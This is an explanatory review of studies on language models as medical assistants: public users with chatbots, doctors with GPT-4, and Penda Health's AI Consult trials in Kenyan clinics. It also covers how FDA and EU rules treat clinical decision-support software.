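Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when members of the public use an LLM. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions the patient might have, and their combined lists became the reference standard.

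The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted. Participants read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a level of care, and named the conditions they had considered. Naming one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

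| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks it after the conversation | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

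The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people with a model. This implies a success rate of up to about 48% for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Across all groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

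### Where the answers got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before participants had anything to accept or reject, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Some of the first loss came from what participants typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details a doctor would have asked for. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful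 the model's reply could be.

The models also made mistakes. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of such bleeding. The first reply was still dangerous, because a patient who doesn't know that suddenness matters has no reason to mention it.

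The second loss seems to come from participants' difficulty choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 39% were on the list. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

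Comparing the models' 95% with the participants' 34.5% is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the models alone read a complete description written by doctors. Those figures also measure whether the condition was named correctly, whereas a patient's safety depends more on choosing the right level of care. The gap was smaller for level of care, where the models alone were right in 56% of cases and the participants in at most 44%. A participant who always chose the level of care that the model chose alone would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

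The participants were also acting out written scenarios for a flat £2.25, and none of them was in pain. A real patient can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, but may describe her symptoms less calmly. The conditions were common, which probably helped people who searched the web. The researchers collected the data in 2024. They expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

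### Tests that leave out real users

To see whether examination questions would have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

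Developers also test chatbots on simulated patients played by a second language model. The researchers ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57% of the time. Their answers also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

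Simulated patients' success on a scenario only weakly predicted whether real people would choose the right level of care, and did not detectably predict whether they would identify the right conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. The difference in average scores between simulated patients and real people is better supported, and it suggests that a chatbot could pass a simulated trial and still fail with the public.

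### Doctors with a language model

Doctors might be expected to gain more, because they know which symptoms matter and can recognise a good suggestion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, they had an hour for up to six cases. Their scores depended on the diagnoses they considered, the findings they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed.

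*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, so the doctors with access to it failed to use much of the information it could have provided.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not test these explanations. Part of GPT-4's lead may also reflect the scoring, since a model can easily write out every finding for and against a diagnosis, while a doctor with nine minutes per case may leave some out.

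A later trial had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those without it. The questions had no clear right answers, so the scores measured agreement with criteria that experts had drawn up. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a version of GPT-4 that its developers built in response to Goh's result, with instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) concludes from such work that benefits may be larger when doctors are trained in AI or the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

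### When the model is wrong

A higher average score can hide cases in which the model misled the doctor, and experimenters can find these only if they know which advice was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. The review reports that correct advice raised their probability of a correct decision tenfold, but this must refer to the odds, unless they were right at most 10% of the time without advice.

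Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time unaided. Ten times the odds would raise that to 94% when the advice is right. If wrong advice lowers it to 40%, and the advice is right in a share *p* of cases, her overall accuracy in per cent is

94*p* + 40(1 − *p*).

This exceeds 60 whenever *p* is above about 37%. If the model is right 90% of the time, she would be right in about 89% of cases. On average, she would do much better with the advice, although it would make her worse in one case out of ten.

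*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice misleads trainees more often, as in the radiology experiments, and people defer more to advice that is harder to check.

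### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

These trials used written or simulated cases, while Penda Health has used a language model with real patients. The company runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda began with something close to an expert system. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda made other improvements at the same time. But the trees were too narrow for the variety of patients the officers saw. In 2024, Penda added a language model that officers could consult by clicking a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits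 and often ignored good advice.

AI Consult, the version Penda introduced in January 2025, starts automatically. When an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks what she has entered so far. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell means there is a comment she can open. A red message means there is a serious concern, which she has to acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her decision or keep it.

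Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits over 11 weeks, beginning with a month in which staff got used to the tool. Doctors who did not know about AI Consult rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The table covers the period after that first month. Its error rates are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

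| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The doctors rating the errors often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.22 for treatment errors and 0.23 for diagnostic errors, compared with about 0.18 for MYCIN's evaluators on the same scale. As with MYCIN, such disagreement shrinks the differences between scores, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

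A more serious concern is that the doctors rated care from the records, without seeing the patients. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 in the other group. A doctor reading a fuller note may find fewer faults even if the patient received the same care. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, which a rater can judge only from the note. When OpenAI's models rated the records instead, the reduction in treatment errors was larger (19% to 22%), perhaps because the officers had been writing for a similar model.

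OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The blinding gives some protection against bias, but both companies had an interest in a good result.

### How the officers' responses changed

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red warning still in place. For comparison, it also ran AI Consult in the background for officers who could not see its warnings, as in a silent trial. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning, so the officers who could see the warnings were doing little about them.

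Penda then sped up the software, appointed staff at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told officers how their rates compared with those of their peers. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6% in the first month to 16% afterwards, and the reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% to 13%. Neither first-month reduction was statistically significant.

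The share of visits with a red warning on the first check also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but did not fall in the other group. Officers in the AI group may have learned to avoid common mistakes or to write notes that didn't trigger warnings, and probably did some of both.

Penda's measure rewards officers for resolving red warnings, whether or not the warnings are right. An officer who correctly overrules one counts the same as an officer who ignores it. The raters' verdicts show how much the colours were worth:

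| Final colour | Rated diagnostic error | Rated treatment error | Rated error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A red warning about treatment was therefore a useful sign of a treatment error, although the raters found no such error in about a third of the visits that ended with one. A green tick for treatment was weak reassurance, because the raters found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a tick. The colours for tests were unrelated to the raters' verdicts, so an officer with well-calibrated trust would give more weight to the treatment warnings than to the test warnings.

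Two deaths show the value and the limits of the warnings. A young adult with chest pain saw an officer who didn't have the tool, while the program, running hidden from the officer, produced several red warnings. An infant with low oxygen levels saw an officer who did have the tool, and it recommended giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the officer saw that message, because red warnings were not yet displaying reliably. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the program's advice had caused harm.

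### Fewer recorded errors, but similar outcomes

Fewer errors in the records do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. What patients do after a visit can also be misleading. Patients who received drugs that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

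A second trial, this one funded by the Gates Foundation, mainly examined patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, as reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

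The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined to include returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which officers had the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

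The adjusted result favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. Suppose one clinic has a failure rate of 4% without the tool and 3% with it, and an easier clinic has 1% without it and 0.5% with it. If officers with the tool see 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 200 at the second, while those without it see 400 and 600, the overall failure rate is higher with the tool (2.6% against 2.2%) even though it is lower at each clinic.

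The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. They estimated that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial may also have missed benefits that appear later. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her identify a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Finding it could matter greatly to that child without affecting treatment failure within two weeks.

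As in the first study, the records were better with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 70% greater. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents these ratings as evidence of better decision-making. But the trial found no significant difference in antibiotic use for fever, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or began treating it. The trial therefore provides stronger evidence of better notes than of better care. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

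### What regulators require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) distinguishes "device" software, which the FDA regulates, from "non-device" software, which is exempt. Developers of exempt software do not have to show the FDA how accurate it is before people use it.

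Software must meet four conditions to be exempt. The one that matters most here is that it must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software (Hardian Health, *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*). According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm.

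Exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatment options. Under the 2026 guidance, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports, the FDA will no longer enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to the National Law Review, the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether independent review is possible. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not define "time-critical" and covers only software for professionals. The guidance therefore offers little help with chatbots that advise patients directly, as in the study by Bean and colleagues.

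The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include most medical software that needs approval from an outside body. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments have delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, medical devices must still comply with the EU's existing device rules.

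### Can clinicians review the advice independently?

The American condition concerns what the software is meant to enable. A program could satisfy it even if most doctors accepted its recommendations without checking them, as long as the developer intended them to check and supplied the information to do so.

Some advice is easier for an officer to check than other advice. If AI Consult warns her that she has not recorded a child's temperature, she can look at the record. If it warns that a fever doesn't need antibiotics, she needs medical knowledge that she may lack to check it, and she won't know for days whether the child recovers. A description of how the developers validated the model can help a clinic decide whether to buy it, but the officer can learn little from it about whether the advice is right for this child.

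Officers also have little time to review the advice. The median consultation in the second Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes. In the first study, AI Consult produced about 155,000 responses in 20,600 visits, or seven to eight per visit. The colours make this manageable by directing attention to a few responses, but an officer who relies on the colours lets the program select what she reviews.

AI Consult does favour independent judgement in one respect. Its comments, like ImageChecker's marks, come after the user has formed a view. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis at the outset may have no view of their own to compare with the answer.

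Even so, the officers judged the advice poorly. In the second trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed 20% of the warnings, partly followed 57% and did not follow 23%. The panel thought their response was justified in only 28% of cases. This trial had no coaching or ranking to encourage compliance, and the officers were evidently not relying primarily on the program. Their main failing was under-reliance, which the condition on independent review does nothing to prevent.

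Officers would correct more of their mistakes if Penda coached them to follow more of the warnings. But about one warning in 24 would still be unsafe or inappropriate, and officers who had got used to good advice might be less likely to notice the bad warnings. A developer could measure this risk by giving clinicians a mixture of right and deliberately wrong recommendations on simulated patients, in the time they normally have, and counting how often they accept each kind. Frier Levitt's list of disclosures does not include such a test.
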